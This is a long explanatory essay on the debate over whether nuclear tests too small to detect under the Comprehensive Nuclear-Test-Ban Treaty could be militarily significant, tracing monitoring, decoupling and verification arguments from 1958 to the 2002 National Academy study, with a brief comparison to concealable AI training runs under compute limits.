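# Militarily significant yield: the argument about undetectable nuclear tests, and whether it applies to AI training runs

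## The argument that undetected nuclear tests are too small to matter

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in September 1996, bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. Each state that joins promises not to set off a nuclear explosion for any purpose, whether to test a weapon or for something else. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 listed countries with nuclear reactors ratify it. By March 2008, 35 of them had done so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a briefing for members of Congress. The United States signed first, but its Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because senators feared that other countries would test in secret.

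That fear has a real basis, because the treaty bans nuclear tests of any size, but monitoring can't detect the smallest ones. Between 1958 and 1961, while the United States had suspended nuclear testing, its weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore carried out 46 "hydronuclear" tests, which release very little nuclear energy. The largest released less than the equivalent of a hundredth of a pound of TNT. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) acknowledges that remote monitors would probably not detect such a test today if it took place inside a well-designed containment vessel. It adds that even inspectors at the site might struggle to tell the test from experiments that the treaty allows.

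Supporters of the treaty mostly concede this. Their reply, the significance argument, is that violations too small to detect are also too small to be militarily significant, meaning large enough in effect to change the strategic balance between states. Two American expert committees gave the argument its standard form. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) examined how foreign tests that could plausibly escape detection would affect US security. A National Research Council committee updated that work ten years later. Neither committee claimed that cheating was impossible or that a cheater would learn nothing from it.

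### Yield, magnitude and muffled explosions

Yield is the energy that a nuclear explosion releases, measured in tons or kilotons (kt, thousands of tons) of TNT equivalent. The bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki yielded 15 to 20 kt. Hydronuclear tests have very small yields, up to about 2 kg of TNT equivalent in American usage and about 100 kg in Russian usage. Fissioning 0.12 milligrams of uranium or plutonium releases as much energy as 2 kg of TNT, whereas about 1.2 kilograms of plutonium fissioned in the Nagasaki bomb.

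Every known test since 1980 has taken place underground, where seismology is the best way to detect an explosion. The treaty provides for an International Monitoring System (IMS) of 321 stations, 170 of them seismic. The rest record sound in the oceans and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Governments also use their own satellites, sensors and other technical intelligence, known as national technical means.

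An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward and sends a pressure wave through the Earth's interior. Seismologists measure the wave's amplitude at each station, correct for distance and depth, and average the results into a seismic magnitude, written mb. The scale is logarithmic, so a magnitude 4 event produces ten times the amplitude of a magnitude 3 event. About 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4 worldwide, and the count rises roughly tenfold for each unit the threshold drops, so analysts whose network detects smaller events also have many more earthquakes and mine blasts to sort through.

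To get from magnitude to yield, the National Research Council used this formula for small tests in hard rock, in regions where seismic waves travel well:

mb = 4.45 + log10(yield in kt)

In 2007, the smallest event that the main IMS seismic stations would detect nine times out of ten in Asia, Europe and North Africa was about magnitude 3.4. In most of Russia, large parts of China and all of North Korea, where rock transmits seismic waves well, that magnitude corresponds to a yield of about 0.09 kt, or 90 tons (3.4 − 4.45 = −1.05, and 10^−1.05 ≈ 0.09). In regions of poorer propagation, such as Iran and much of Turkey, the constant is 4.05 instead of 4.45, so the same magnitude corresponds to about 0.22 kt, two and a half times as much.

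The formula applies only to small explosions. Past tests above about 1 kt fit a shallower line, with 0.75 in front of the logarithm, because testers buried larger bombs deeper. The committee doubted that anyone would bury a very small test as deep as that line implies, so below magnitude 4 it used a factor of 1. This was the cautious choice, because the 0.75 line would turn magnitude 3.4 into roughly 0.04 kt and make the monitoring seem more than twice as sensitive.

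All these figures assume a fully coupled explosion, one in close contact with the surrounding rock, which gives the strongest signal for its yield. A cheater can weaken the signal by setting off the device in a large underground cavity. If the cavity is big enough, its walls spring back without cracking, and most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside. The decoupling factor is the actual yield divided by the yield of a coupled explosion that would give the same signal. The highest factor on record, 70, comes from the American Sterling test of 1966, in a salt cavity that an earlier 5.3 kt explosion had created. Sterling yielded 380 tons but gave the signal of a coupled explosion of about 5.4 tons.

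Nobody has tried a decoupled nuclear test in hard rock, where the committee expected a factor of 20 to 40. The factor matters because it multiplies the yield that the network would otherwise miss. Multiplying 90 tons by 70, for example, gives more than 6 kt. The committee warned against treating such products as practical limits, because no experience supports a factor of 70 for an explosion as large as a kiloton, and the cavity has to grow in proportion to the yield.

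### Detecting, identifying and verifying

People who argue about the treaty often use "detect" to mean several different things. The National Research Council took its definitions from a 2010 US intelligence estimate. Detection means that analysts know an event of interest happened at a given place. Identification means that they know it was an explosion. They can rule out an explosion if the event was more than about 10 km deep, and they can compare wave types, since explosions efficiently produce pressure waves and earthquakes efficiently produce the slower shear waves. Characterization means that they know the explosion was nuclear, which requires radioactive debris or a distinctive satellite signal. Attribution, the last step, means that they know who was responsible.

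The 90-ton figure refers only to detection. The committee noted that conclusive proof of a nuclear explosion at yields like that would probably take debris or even an on-site inspection. An inspection is possible only once the treaty is in force, and it needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council. Detection by the network would therefore establish only that a suspicious event happened at a known location, and governments would then have to decide what to do about it.

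By convention, the detection threshold is the smallest event that a system would detect with 90 percent probability. A cheater cares instead about the evasion threshold, the largest event with only a 10 percent chance of detection. For the network and regions above, the detection threshold is magnitude 3.4, or 90 tons, and the evasion threshold is about magnitude 3.0, or about 35 tons. A test between these yields has a 10 to 90 percent chance of detection, so neither the monitors nor the cheater can be sure of the outcome.

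Verification is a judgment about whether monitoring is good enough. The usual standard is effective verification, which the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze defined in 1988 as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the violator its benefit. The standard therefore depends on the yield at which tests become militarily significant and the yield at which monitors can detect them. The Congressional Research Service illustrated this with invented numbers. If tests above 0.1 kt had significant military value but monitors could detect only tests above 10 kt, nobody could effectively verify the treaty. If the two numbers were swapped, the treaty would meet the standard, although monitors would still miss every test below 0.1 kt.

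### What a test is for

The yield a tester needs depends on the weapon. A simple fission weapon brings uranium or plutonium together so that a runaway chain reaction blows it apart. A boosted fission weapon uses that explosion to fuse a little deuterium and tritium gas, which releases neutrons that make more of the uranium or plutonium fission. A two-stage thermonuclear weapon uses a fission or boosted device, the primary, to compress a separate secondary, which releases energy by both fusion and fission.

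The physicist Richard Garwin, a supporter of the treaty, testified about what the United States had gained from testing. The Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs each weighed about 9,000 pounds. A two-stage bomb that the United States tested in 1957 weighed some 400 pounds and yielded 74 kt, about a hundred times as much energy per pound. A bomb that light fits on many more kinds of missile and aircraft. The significance argument is mostly about whether a country could make such progress through tests small enough to hide.

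### The argument in five premises

Written out, the significance argument has five premises.

1. Above some yield, monitors would probably detect a test, even if the tester tried to hide it.
2. Advances that change the strategic balance need tests above some yield of their own.
3. The yield that such advances need is higher than the yield that a cheater can hide.
4. Developing a weapon takes several tests, so the risk of discovery accumulates.
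5. Whatever small tests do give a cheater, the cheater could get without testing, or other states could counter without resuming tests themselves.

The first three amount to two estimates and a comparison between them. The National Research Council judged that hiding a test becomes less and less credible above about 1 kt, and that Russia and China could not confidently deploy strategic weapons outside their past test experience without several multi-kiloton tests. If both estimates are right, there is a gap between the yields that can be hidden and the yields that matter, but raising the first estimate or lowering the second by a factor of about five would close it. This is why so much of the debate has been about decoupling, which can look like a dispute over salt geology.

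The yield that matters also differs from country to country. Russia has a long record of very small tests and the expertise to learn from them, while a newcomer might want a single larger explosion to show that its first design works. The effect on the "strategic balance" depends on which country is threatened. The two American committees were weighing threats to the United States, but a crude weapon that matters little to the United States could matter a great deal to a neighbouring country. The 2012 committee accepted that low-yield tests could help a less experienced state make progress towards an inefficient fission weapon that might pose a regional threat.

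The risk of detection accumulates with each test. A cheater with a 90 percent chance of hiding one test has an 81 percent chance of hiding two, a 73 percent chance of hiding three, and a less than even chance of hiding seven. This assumes the tests are independent, but a cheater could learn along the way. Treaty opponents pointed out to the Congressional Research Service that a signatory could set off a large mining blast and look up how the network registered it, since every signatory can receive IMS data. Repetition also adds little risk at the smallest yields, where the chance of detection is close to zero each time. Some purposes need only one test. The 2012 committee gave the examples of a nuclear power that wants to confirm a warhead repair and a new one that wants to confirm its first implosion bomb, as the United States did with the Trinity test.

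The argument therefore depends heavily on the fifth premise, which has to cover everything the other four don't. It makes two claims. The first is that small tests are often unnecessary, because a country with no test experience and a modest industrial base could confidently build a single-stage, unboosted weapon without testing if it had enough fissile material. The second is that the United States could respond to any gains from such tests without resuming its own. The committee thought this second claim highly likely to be true. But it sets a fairly lenient standard of harm, since a rival's new weapon might be costly or frightening even if an American test weren't the right response.

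The committee added that a state could make these undetectable advances whether or not the treaty was in force. This is hard to dispute as a point about detection, but it leaves out an asymmetry that worries the treaty's opponents, who expect that the United States would give up small tests under a treaty and a cheater would not. How much this asymmetry matters depends on what small tests are good for, which brings the argument back to the second premise.

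### The same question about AI training runs

A similar question now arises about artificial intelligence. In a training run, a developer produces an AI model by passing very large amounts of data through a program on many specialised chips, often for weeks or months, and adjusting the program's internal numbers until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Governments could agree to limit training compute much as the CTBT limits yield, but some runs would be concealable, meaning small enough that the other parties would probably not detect them. Would the largest concealable run still be too small to produce a model that changes the strategic balance? The yield needed to test a given bomb design stays much the same from one decade to the next, but the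 training compute needed for a given capability falls every year as developers find more efficient methods. A run that is too small to matter when governments sign an agreement may therefore matter a few years later.

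## From the first test-ban talks to the Senate's rejection, 1958 to 1999

American officials began weighing the military value of secret tests before test-ban negotiations started. In January 1958 the National Security Council, which advises the US president on defence and foreign policy, commissioned a study of what the United States and the Soviet Union would each lose by halting tests, and whether anyone could monitor a halt. The physicist Hans Bethe chaired the working group, whose members came from the weapons laboratories, the Pentagon, the Air Force and the CIA. The group reported in March.

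The panel had very little seismic evidence. Only one underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7 kt Rainier test in Nevada the previous September, had fully contained its radioactive debris. The US Air Force's stations around the Soviet Union could already detect underground explosions of about 10 kt or more. The panel estimated that about 70 stations inside the Soviet Union and China would let monitors detect explosions down to 1 kt. Censors have removed most of the yields from the published main report but left many in the appendices, which Lay circulated to a few agencies in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (1958).

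Telling the explosions from earthquakes was much harder. About 2,500 earthquakes a year in the two countries gave signals at least as strong as those from a 1 kt explosion, and analysts would not be able to rule out a bomb in some 300 of them. For signals equivalent to 5 kt or more, that number fell to about 35. Inspectors would have to visit the sites and perhaps drill for debris.

In one appendix, Bethe and his colleague Harold Brown warned that these figures described the size of the signal, not the yield. By choosing soft ground or digging out a large chamber, a tester might make 10 kt look like 1 kt and, with more difficulty, 50 kt look like 5 kt. Richards and Zavales report in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) that Edward Teller, the physicist who led the opposition to a test ban, accused the panel of ignoring deliberate evasion. The appendix, which was secret at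 the time, shows that the panel had considered it.

The panel had already made most of the argument about militarily significant yield. It estimated that a lightweight thermonuclear warhead would probably require a test at about a quarter of its full yield, and some other designs a test at about an eighth. A 400 kt warhead, for example, would need a test of 50 to 100 kt, far above the yields that the 70 stations would miss. The panel concluded that under such a system the Soviet Union couldn't significantly improve its weapons, "except for small yields", without running a great risk of discovery, and that the risk would rise rapidly if it needed several tests. Its CIA member thought that a much smaller network, backed by inspectors, would be enough to deter a significant programme, even though it couldn't guarantee proof of a very small test.

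The missing part was a judgement about the strategic balance. The panel expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every class of warhead by the end of 1958, and it expected further testing to bring both countries to about the same level. A halt would preserve the American lead, but it would also stop American work on light warheads for missiles such as the submarine-launched Polaris, while the Soviet Union would probably already have weapons for most of its major needs. The members couldn't agree on whether a halt would be a net military advantage. Richards and Zavales write that the panel found the risks small and the political advantages large, but the declassified report contains no such finding. The Defense Department sent its views on the military losses, but according to a second memorandum from Lay, the panel left them out of its study because they were partly outside its technical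 remit.

### Five kilotons, twenty kilotons and the big hole

In July 1958 scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to police a test ban. The American delegation wanted to detect and identify 90 percent of events equivalent to 1 kt or more, and calculated that this would take about 650 stations worldwide. Yevgeni Federov, who led the Soviet delegation, had proposed 100 to 110 and made clear that his government wouldn't accept 650. The head of the British delegation, William Penney, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships. He thought this network would identify 90 percent of events of 5 kt or more, and both sides agreed to recommend a similar system. The 5 kt figure thus came from a compromise over the number of stations, not from a judgement about how much a weapons designer could learn from a 5 kt test.

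The 5 kt detection threshold lasted less than five months. In January 1959 the American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that underground tests in Nevada the previous October had produced weaker signals than expected, and that the threshold was closer to 20 kt. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American scientists at Geneva, assured officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier results. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5 kt explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. Romney had greatly overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated the sensitivity of the proposed network.

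A second setback came from Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. At Teller's request, he calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity might shrink its seismic signal by a factor of as much as 300. That would raise a 5 kt threshold to 1,500 kt and make a ban on underground tests close to unenforceable. A government panel under Lloyd Berkner reviewed the problem in March 1959 and thought a factor of ten was more likely, which would still raise the threshold to 50 kt.

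Later that year the Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group tried to agree on an estimate. Its scientists reported that it was very difficult to say what the system could do below about 20 kt, even if nobody tested in a large hole. They expected improved equipment to detect all 385 Soviet earthquakes a year in the 2 to 5 kt range but to leave 300 of them unidentified. They also warned that engineers might still not know after several years whether large holes were practical.

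Soviet negotiators asked why a country that was serious about an agreement would spend money on ways to get around it. They eventually conceded that Latter's theory was valid but said nobody had shown it would work in practice. Their doubt was reasonable, given the trouble the Americans had in testing it. An American project to test decoupling planned a cavity for a 100-ton explosion in 1962, at a cost of $3.2 million and a year's work. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting on the cavity. The Sterling test of 1966 finally gave a measured decoupling factor of 70.

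### A limit drawn at the edge of detection

On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty to get around the problem. It would ban tests in the atmosphere and under water, and would ban underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American experts took to mean about 20 kt. About 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory would deter cheating, and joint research would lower the threshold over time. The treaty didn't depend on the significance argument, because a test too small to police would also be legal. Its drawback was that it would allow underground tests of up to about 20 kt, roughly the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, which few people would have called militarily insignificant.

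The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March, provided that the parties also stopped testing below it for the time being. Neither side knew what it had agreed to, because the conversion from magnitude to yield was wrong and differed between test sites. The formulas that Richards and Zavales collected give these yields for the proposed limit:

| Formula (Y is yield in kt) | Place | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
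|---|---|---|
| mb = 3.9 + 0.67 × log10(Y) | Nevada, as Romney estimated it in 1960 | about 19 kt |
| mb = 3.92 + 0.81 × log10(Y) | Nevada, on data published in 1981 | about 10 kt |
| mb = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(Y) | East Kazakhstan, on data published in 1992 | about 2.5 kt |

The same magnitude limit would have restricted tests in East Kazakhstan, which became the main Soviet test site, to about a quarter of the yield allowed in Nevada.

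The talks stalled over inspections, and President Kennedy's advisers went back to the question that Bethe's group had left open. In March 1961 a panel under Fisk sent its findings on weapons development, with and without evasion, to John McCloy, Kennedy's adviser on disarmament. Fisk explained in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy* that he had left out the section on what the findings meant for military forces because it was unfinished. That July the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing (1961), under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, went further. Its members thought that, with only American monitoring, the Soviet Union could very likely hide a limited number of underground tests in the kiloton range. If it tested secretly and the United States didn't test at all, it could gain technological superiority in three to four years.

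The panel's estimate was for "extensive testing", and the panel thought only a few tests were likely to escape detection, so the estimate isn't a flat denial of the significance argument. The panel also said that the chance of discovery would grow with the amount of testing. The significance argument therefore depends on whether a cheater could run a useful programme with few enough tests to escape detection, and the published summary doesn't settle that. The panel saw no single American test as so urgent that a reasonable delay would be critical.

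The Soviet Union openly ended its moratorium on 31 August 1961 and within weeks had started the largest test series in its history. American intelligence had predicted something similar in 1957, when it judged that a Soviet government with an overriding need to test would denounce a moratorium and blame the West rather than risk being caught testing in secret.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

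In the winter of 1961–62, the American Gnome test, a 3 kt explosion in salt, gave signals strong enough for seismologists to record in Japan and Sweden. But analysts put its depth at about 130 km when it was really about 350 metres, so under the rules being discussed they would have classed it as an earthquake. They also misplaced it on the map by enough that inspectors would have searched the wrong area. These errors came from uneven wave speeds in the Earth's crust, which seismologists could correct for only in places where they had enough data.

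In 1962 Paul Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defense, led a panel on which tests could be detected under the proposed treaties. It estimated that the monitoring system in the American draft would detect underground tests down to about 1.5 to 3 kt in volcanic tuff and 10 to 20 kt in loose sediment. Nitze, who later gave effective verification its standard definition, told senators that undetected tests below thresholds like these would still let the Soviet Union study most of the important principles of weapon design, including those of neutron weapons.

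By then the dispute had narrowed to the number of inspections. Kennedy asked for eight to ten a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three. They also disagreed on the number of automatic seismic stations. The United States might have settled for seven, and the Soviet Union offered three. Even if they had compromised, Kennedy would probably have lacked the two-thirds Senate vote he needed. In March 1963 Romney testified that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200.

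In July 1963 Khrushchev agreed to a ban that covered only the atmosphere, space and the oceans, where governments could check each other with their own instruments. The Limited Test Ban Treaty required no inspections, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had made their support conditional on an extensive programme of underground testing. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, so exempting these tests, the hardest to verify, removed most of the treaty's effect on weapons.

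Seismologists found a better way to identify explosions just too late for the 1963 talks. An explosion produces surface waves several times weaker than those from an earthquake whose waves through the Earth's interior are equally strong. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. They also think the network proposed in 1958 would have worked down to magnitude 3 instead of 4 if it had been built.

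### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union concluded in 1974, allowed underground tests up to 150 kt, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Unlike the 1960 proposal, it set the limit far above the smallest explosion that seismologists could identify. By then they could routinely tell explosions from earthquakes down to about magnitude 4.5, which by the later formulas above corresponds to about 5 kt in Nevada and little more than 1 kt in East Kazakhstan. The legal limit was therefore about 30 times the identification limit in Nevada and more than 100 times that in East Kazakhstan, so a test that broke the treaty would have been easy to detect.

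The two governments argued about verification anyway, because monitors had to measure a test's yield, not just detect it. By the East Kazakhstan formula, a legal 150 kt test has a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who wrongly assumed Nevada geology would estimate about 470 kt, more than three times the limit. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Reagan administration rejected the treaty over verification concerns and negotiated new verification rules from 1987, and the treaty took effect only in 1990.

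Supporters of the 150 kt limit did not need to claim that undetected tests were harmless, because most militarily useful tests that a cheater could hide from seismographs were legal anyway. When a limit is well above the detection threshold, large violations are easy to police, but violations just over the limit are still hard to police. Such a limit also constrains weapons much less than a lower one would.

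### Nitze's standard and Baker's

The argument about marginal violations reached a critical point in 1988, when the Senate was considering a treaty to eliminate intermediate-range missiles. That year, Nitze set out his standard of effective verification, which a government can meet even if it misses small violations, as long as it catches the militarily significant ones in time.

In 1991, when the Senate was considering START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also allow detection of marginal violations "that do not present immediate risk to U.S. security", according to *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the CTBT* (2009). His addition makes sense for a treaty that limits numbers. A few extra missiles wouldn't change the balance, but finding them would be an early sign of cheating, and a government that waits for a significant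 violation may have little time to respond.

The two standards lead to different conclusions about a test ban. Under Nitze's standard, a supporter of the treaty can admit that monitors will miss a 10-ton explosion if it gives the tester no important advantage. Under Baker's, the miss counts against the treaty even though the explosion is harmless. Baker didn't say that monitors had to catch every marginal violation, and no test ban could meet such a demand. But his standard doesn't specify how many misses are too many, so opponents of the CTBT could use it in a way that they couldn't use Nitze's.

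### Zero yield

President Clinton at first considered a temporary test ban that would allow very small explosions. On 11 August 1995 he announced that the United States would seek a "true zero yield" ban of unlimited duration, and said that this would speed up the negotiations.

A week earlier the government had released the conclusions of a study by JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise it on defence. In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) examined whether further underground tests at various yield limits would add significantly to confidence in American warheads. They found that tests of up to 500 tons could help, because a warhead begins to boost at that yield, but only if the United States kept repeating them. Tests too small to start boosting were of limited value for this purpose. On 4 August a senator quoted the conclusions out of context to support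 $50 million for hydronuclear tests, and the Department of Energy released the full text the same day.

Treaty supporters could also take this as evidence about cheaters. If the American laboratories, after decades of testing, would learn little from explosions below a few hundred tons, others might not learn much either. But the JASON scientists were asking how to keep proven designs reliable, while a newcomer would be trying to find out whether its first design works. They also found that boosting tests have some value, so a cheater who could hide a 500-ton explosion in a cavity might want to run one.

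After Clinton chose a limit of zero, supporters could no longer say that monitors would catch every violation, so they had to argue that the missed ones wouldn't matter. The 1960 proposal had put the legal limit at the edge of detection, and the 1974 treaty had put it far above, but no possible monitoring system can detect explosions all the way down to zero. The negotiators in Geneva designed the International Monitoring System around a baseline of 1 kt, which they regarded as cost-effective. That is half a million times the 2 kg limit in the American definition of a hydronuclear test. Richards and Zavales expected the finished network to do much better, detecting events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America, or about 60 tons in hard rock. Even that would leave a large range of illegal explosions undetected.

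### The Senate debate of October 1999

Clinton needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. Opponents disputed whether the United States could verify compliance, whether it could keep its warheads reliable without testing, and whether the treaty would do anything to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

The most dramatic claim about verification was that a cheater could hide explosions of up to 70 kt. The monitoring system's baseline was 1 kt, and the cavity used in the Sterling test had weakened the signal by a factor of 70, so a 70 kt explosion in a cavity would look like 1 kt. If this were right, the significance argument would fail, because a country could secretly test a device several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

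The physicist David Hafemeister replied that the cavity would have to be a sphere 200 metres across, with a volume of about 4 million cubic metres, 1 km underground. Nobody has built one, and he thought it essentially impossible to build, let alone to use in secret. The Americans had tried for three years to dig a cavity for a 100-ton shot, a 700th of the yield, and had made no progress. A cheater would also have to keep all the radioactive gas underground, keep the workforce quiet and predict the yield correctly, since a larger explosion than planned would crack the walls and give a stronger signal.

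The claim fails even if someone could dig the cavity. The negotiators designed the monitoring system around a 1 kt test, but it could detect smaller explosions. By 2007 the main stations could detect magnitude 3.4, a signal 11 times weaker than a 1 kt test in hard rock would give. Even a 20 kt test muffled by the full factor of 70 would have been detectable, at magnitude 3.9. In 1999 the network was only partly built, so senators had to take some of this on trust. Smaller decoupled tests, up to perhaps a few kilotons, were a more serious possibility, and the dispute over them was about what they could achieve.

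The debate was about the American stockpile as well as verification, and many of the weightiest doubts concerned the stockpile. Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, all former senior officials, wrote that the programme for maintaining warheads without tests was "not sufficiently mature" to replace testing. Six former defence secretaries warned that in 30 years the laboratories would have no one left who had designed or tested a weapon. Senator John Warner said that the case for maintaining the weapons without tests should be "beyond any reasonable doubt". In response, the Clinton administration promised the programme $45 billion over ten years and pledged that the president could withdraw from the treaty if a key warhead could no longer pass its safety and reliability checks.

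On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against. Approval required 67 votes, so 34 senators with doubts about any of these questions were enough to block it.

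## The National Academy of Sciences study of 2002

After the vote, President Clinton asked John Shalikashvili, a retired general who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to find out why the treaty had failed and what might lead the Senate to reconsider it. Shalikashvili met senators from both parties, visited the weapons laboratories and commissioned several technical studies. In April 2000 he asked the National Academy of Sciences, a private society of scholars that advises the federal government, to examine the main technical disputes from the debate.

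John Holdren, who ran a programme on science and public policy at Harvard, chaired the eleven-member committee. Harold Agnew and Albert Narath had directed Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the three American weapons laboratories, and Alvin Trivelpiece had directed Oak Ridge. Charles Larson, a retired admiral, had commanded American forces in the Pacific. Seymour Sack had designed nuclear weapons at Livermore, according to the Acronym Institute's *US National Academy of Sciences Report on CTBT, July 31* (2002). Some members had argued about test bans for decades. Wolfgang Panofsky had led the 1961 panel that warned Kennedy about secret Soviet testing, and Richard Garwin had testified in favour of the treaty.

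The committee started work in July 2000, using mostly classified material, and finished a draft that December. Classification checks and peer review delayed publication until July 2002. Shalikashvili had already advised Clinton, in *Findings and Recommendations Concerning the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2001), that the treaty served American interests. But George W. Bush had since become president, and his administration didn't intend to ask the Senate for another vote. It considered the treaty unverifiable and an obstacle to new low-yield warheads for attacking bunkers, according to Physics Today's *NAS Finds No Flaws in Nuclear Treaty* (2002).

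The committee had to answer three questions:

1. Could the United States keep its warheads safe and reliable without testing them?
2. How well could monitors detect tests, including tests in cavities?
3. What could other countries gain from tests too small to detect, or without testing at all, and how would that affect American security?

The significance argument belongs to the third question, although the committee's answer to that question relies on its answers to the other two. The committee was not asked whether the United States should ratify the treaty, and the National Academy of Sciences stressed that this would take political as well as technical judgements.

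### Comparing three worlds

The committee compared a world with no test ban, a world in which everyone obeys the ban, and a world in which some countries test secretly, as far as the monitoring allows. The difference between the first two is the most the treaty could do for the United States, so the committee could ask how much of that benefit secret tests would remove.

The study also separated two kinds of effect. The direct effect of a test is what the tester learns and can then build. The indirect effects are what other countries do in response, such as testing or deploying weapons of their own. A secret test can have indirect effects only if other governments detect or suspect it.

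Without a ban, the established nuclear powers could test underground, and so could India and Pakistan, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons. The United States had conducted more than 1,000 tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union, 215 by France and 45 each by Britain and China, so the committee expected the others to gain more from further testing. India and Pakistan, which claimed six tests each, could learn to make boosted and thermonuclear weapons.

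The committee thought the indirect effects could plausibly be larger still. Many countries regarded a test ban as proof that the nuclear powers were keeping their side of the NPT. If the NPT broke down, North Korea, Iraq and Iran might test, and Japan, South Korea and many others might then build nuclear weapons.

A ban that everyone obeyed wouldn't stop new countries from building simple bombs. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design, and South Africa later built six lighter weapons of the same general type without testing. The committee thought that a technically skilled country could now copy the Nagasaki bomb with some confidence and perhaps, with somewhat less confidence, build one weighing 1,000 to 2,000 pounds. But boosted and thermonuclear weapons would stay with the countries that already had them and anyone they chose to help. The treaty's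 direct benefit was therefore mostly to limit newcomers to heavy, inefficient fission bombs.

The committee concluded that secret testing would remove "very little" of the treaty's benefit. It judged that the worst case of cheating under the treaty would be far less dangerous than the worst case without a treaty, in which many more adversaries would have sophisticated weapons.

The comparison is weakest in its account of a world without a treaty. The worst case there depends on a political forecast about the NPT, which the committee couldn't settle with its expertise in weapons and seismology. That worst case also didn't match the situation in 2002, when 165 countries had signed the treaty and the United States, though it hadn't ratified, hadn't tested for ten years. A senator who expected that restraint to last would have seen less benefit in ratifying, so the same amount of cheating would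 have removed a larger share of that benefit.

### How the committee arrived at 1 or 2 kilotons

The committee expected the main seismic stations of a completed IMS to detect fully coupled explosions of 30 to 60 tons in hard rock across most of Europe, Asia and North Africa. It used a rounder figure of 100 tons for its overall conclusion. At Novaya Zemlya, the Russian Arctic test site, it put the detection limit at 10 tons or less.

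These estimates were much better than the 1 kt that the treaty's negotiators had planned for. The improvement came from regional waves, which travel through the Earth's outer layers and stay strong for up to about 1,200 km. After the Soviet Union broke up, outside seismologists got access to regional records from Central Asia and found 26 nuclear explosions at the Semipalatinsk site that they had not recognised from distant signals. Most were below 1 kt.

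Multiplying 100 tons by the largest measured decoupling factor, 70, gives 7 kt. The National Academy of Sciences committee rejected this as a realistic limit because that factor came from the small Sterling test, and the Soviet Union had achieved much less decoupling in a larger one. In 1976 it set off 8 to 10 kt in a salt cavity with an average radius of 37 metres, big enough to fully muffle about 3 kt. The signal shrank by a factor of only about 15, and stations as far away as Canada recorded a magnitude of about 4.1.

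Keeping the radioactivity underground would be another problem. Fully muffling 1 kt at a depth of about 1 km requires a spherical cavity 25 metres in radius. The explosion pushes gas at about 150 atmospheres against some 8,000 square metres of wall, and the gas could escape through any of the many cracks in hard rock. According to Russian accounts, every underground test at Novaya Zemlya and about half of those at Semipalatinsk released radioactivity. Most of the usual methods of sealing a test also require the explosion to be in close contact with the rock, which a cavity prevents.

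Besides the problems of secrecy and yield control that Hafemeister raised, a cheater would have to find suitable geology in a remote place and hide the excavated material. The committee argued that a cheater would have to solve all these problems at once, and usually for several tests, while avoiding detection by the IMS, American intelligence and thousands of seismometers that scientists run for other reasons, although some experts were confident that they could solve particular problems.

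The committee judged that nobody could confidently hide an underground test larger than 1 or 2 kt. It didn't derive this number from a calculation, and it admitted that monitoring experts had never agreed on a maximum. The figure is at least consistent with the evidence. With a detection threshold of 100 tons, hiding 1 or 2 kt requires a decoupling factor of 10 to 20. The Soviet test had achieved about 15, and experiments with chemical explosives typically 10 to 30. Hiding a test behind a mine blast wouldn't raise the limit much. Mines usually fire many small charges in sequence, so without a cavity the nuclear yield couldn't exceed about a tenth of the total blast.

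The judgement is about what a cheater could count on hiding, and a test near the limit would still risk being detected. Shalikashvili thought this uncertainty was useful because a cheater who can't tell where the limit lies may decide not to try, and he cared as much about deterring violations as detecting them. The 2002 committee didn't attach probabilities to its limit, but the National Research Council committee that updated its work in 2012 estimated the chances of evasion at particular yields.

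### What a tester could learn at each yield

The committee then assessed what countries could achieve with tests of different sizes if they tried, grouping the countries by test experience and design skill. The table below summarizes its findings.

| Yield of test | Could a cheater hide it? | Less experienced countries | More experienced countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The treaty allows it | Simple, heavy fission weapons | The same, plus some insight into boosted designs |
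| Below 0.1 ton | Probably | Safety tests, with difficulty | Safety tests; unboosted weapons of about 10 tons |
| 0.1 to 10 tons | Probably | Safety tests | Unboosted weapons of about 100 tons |
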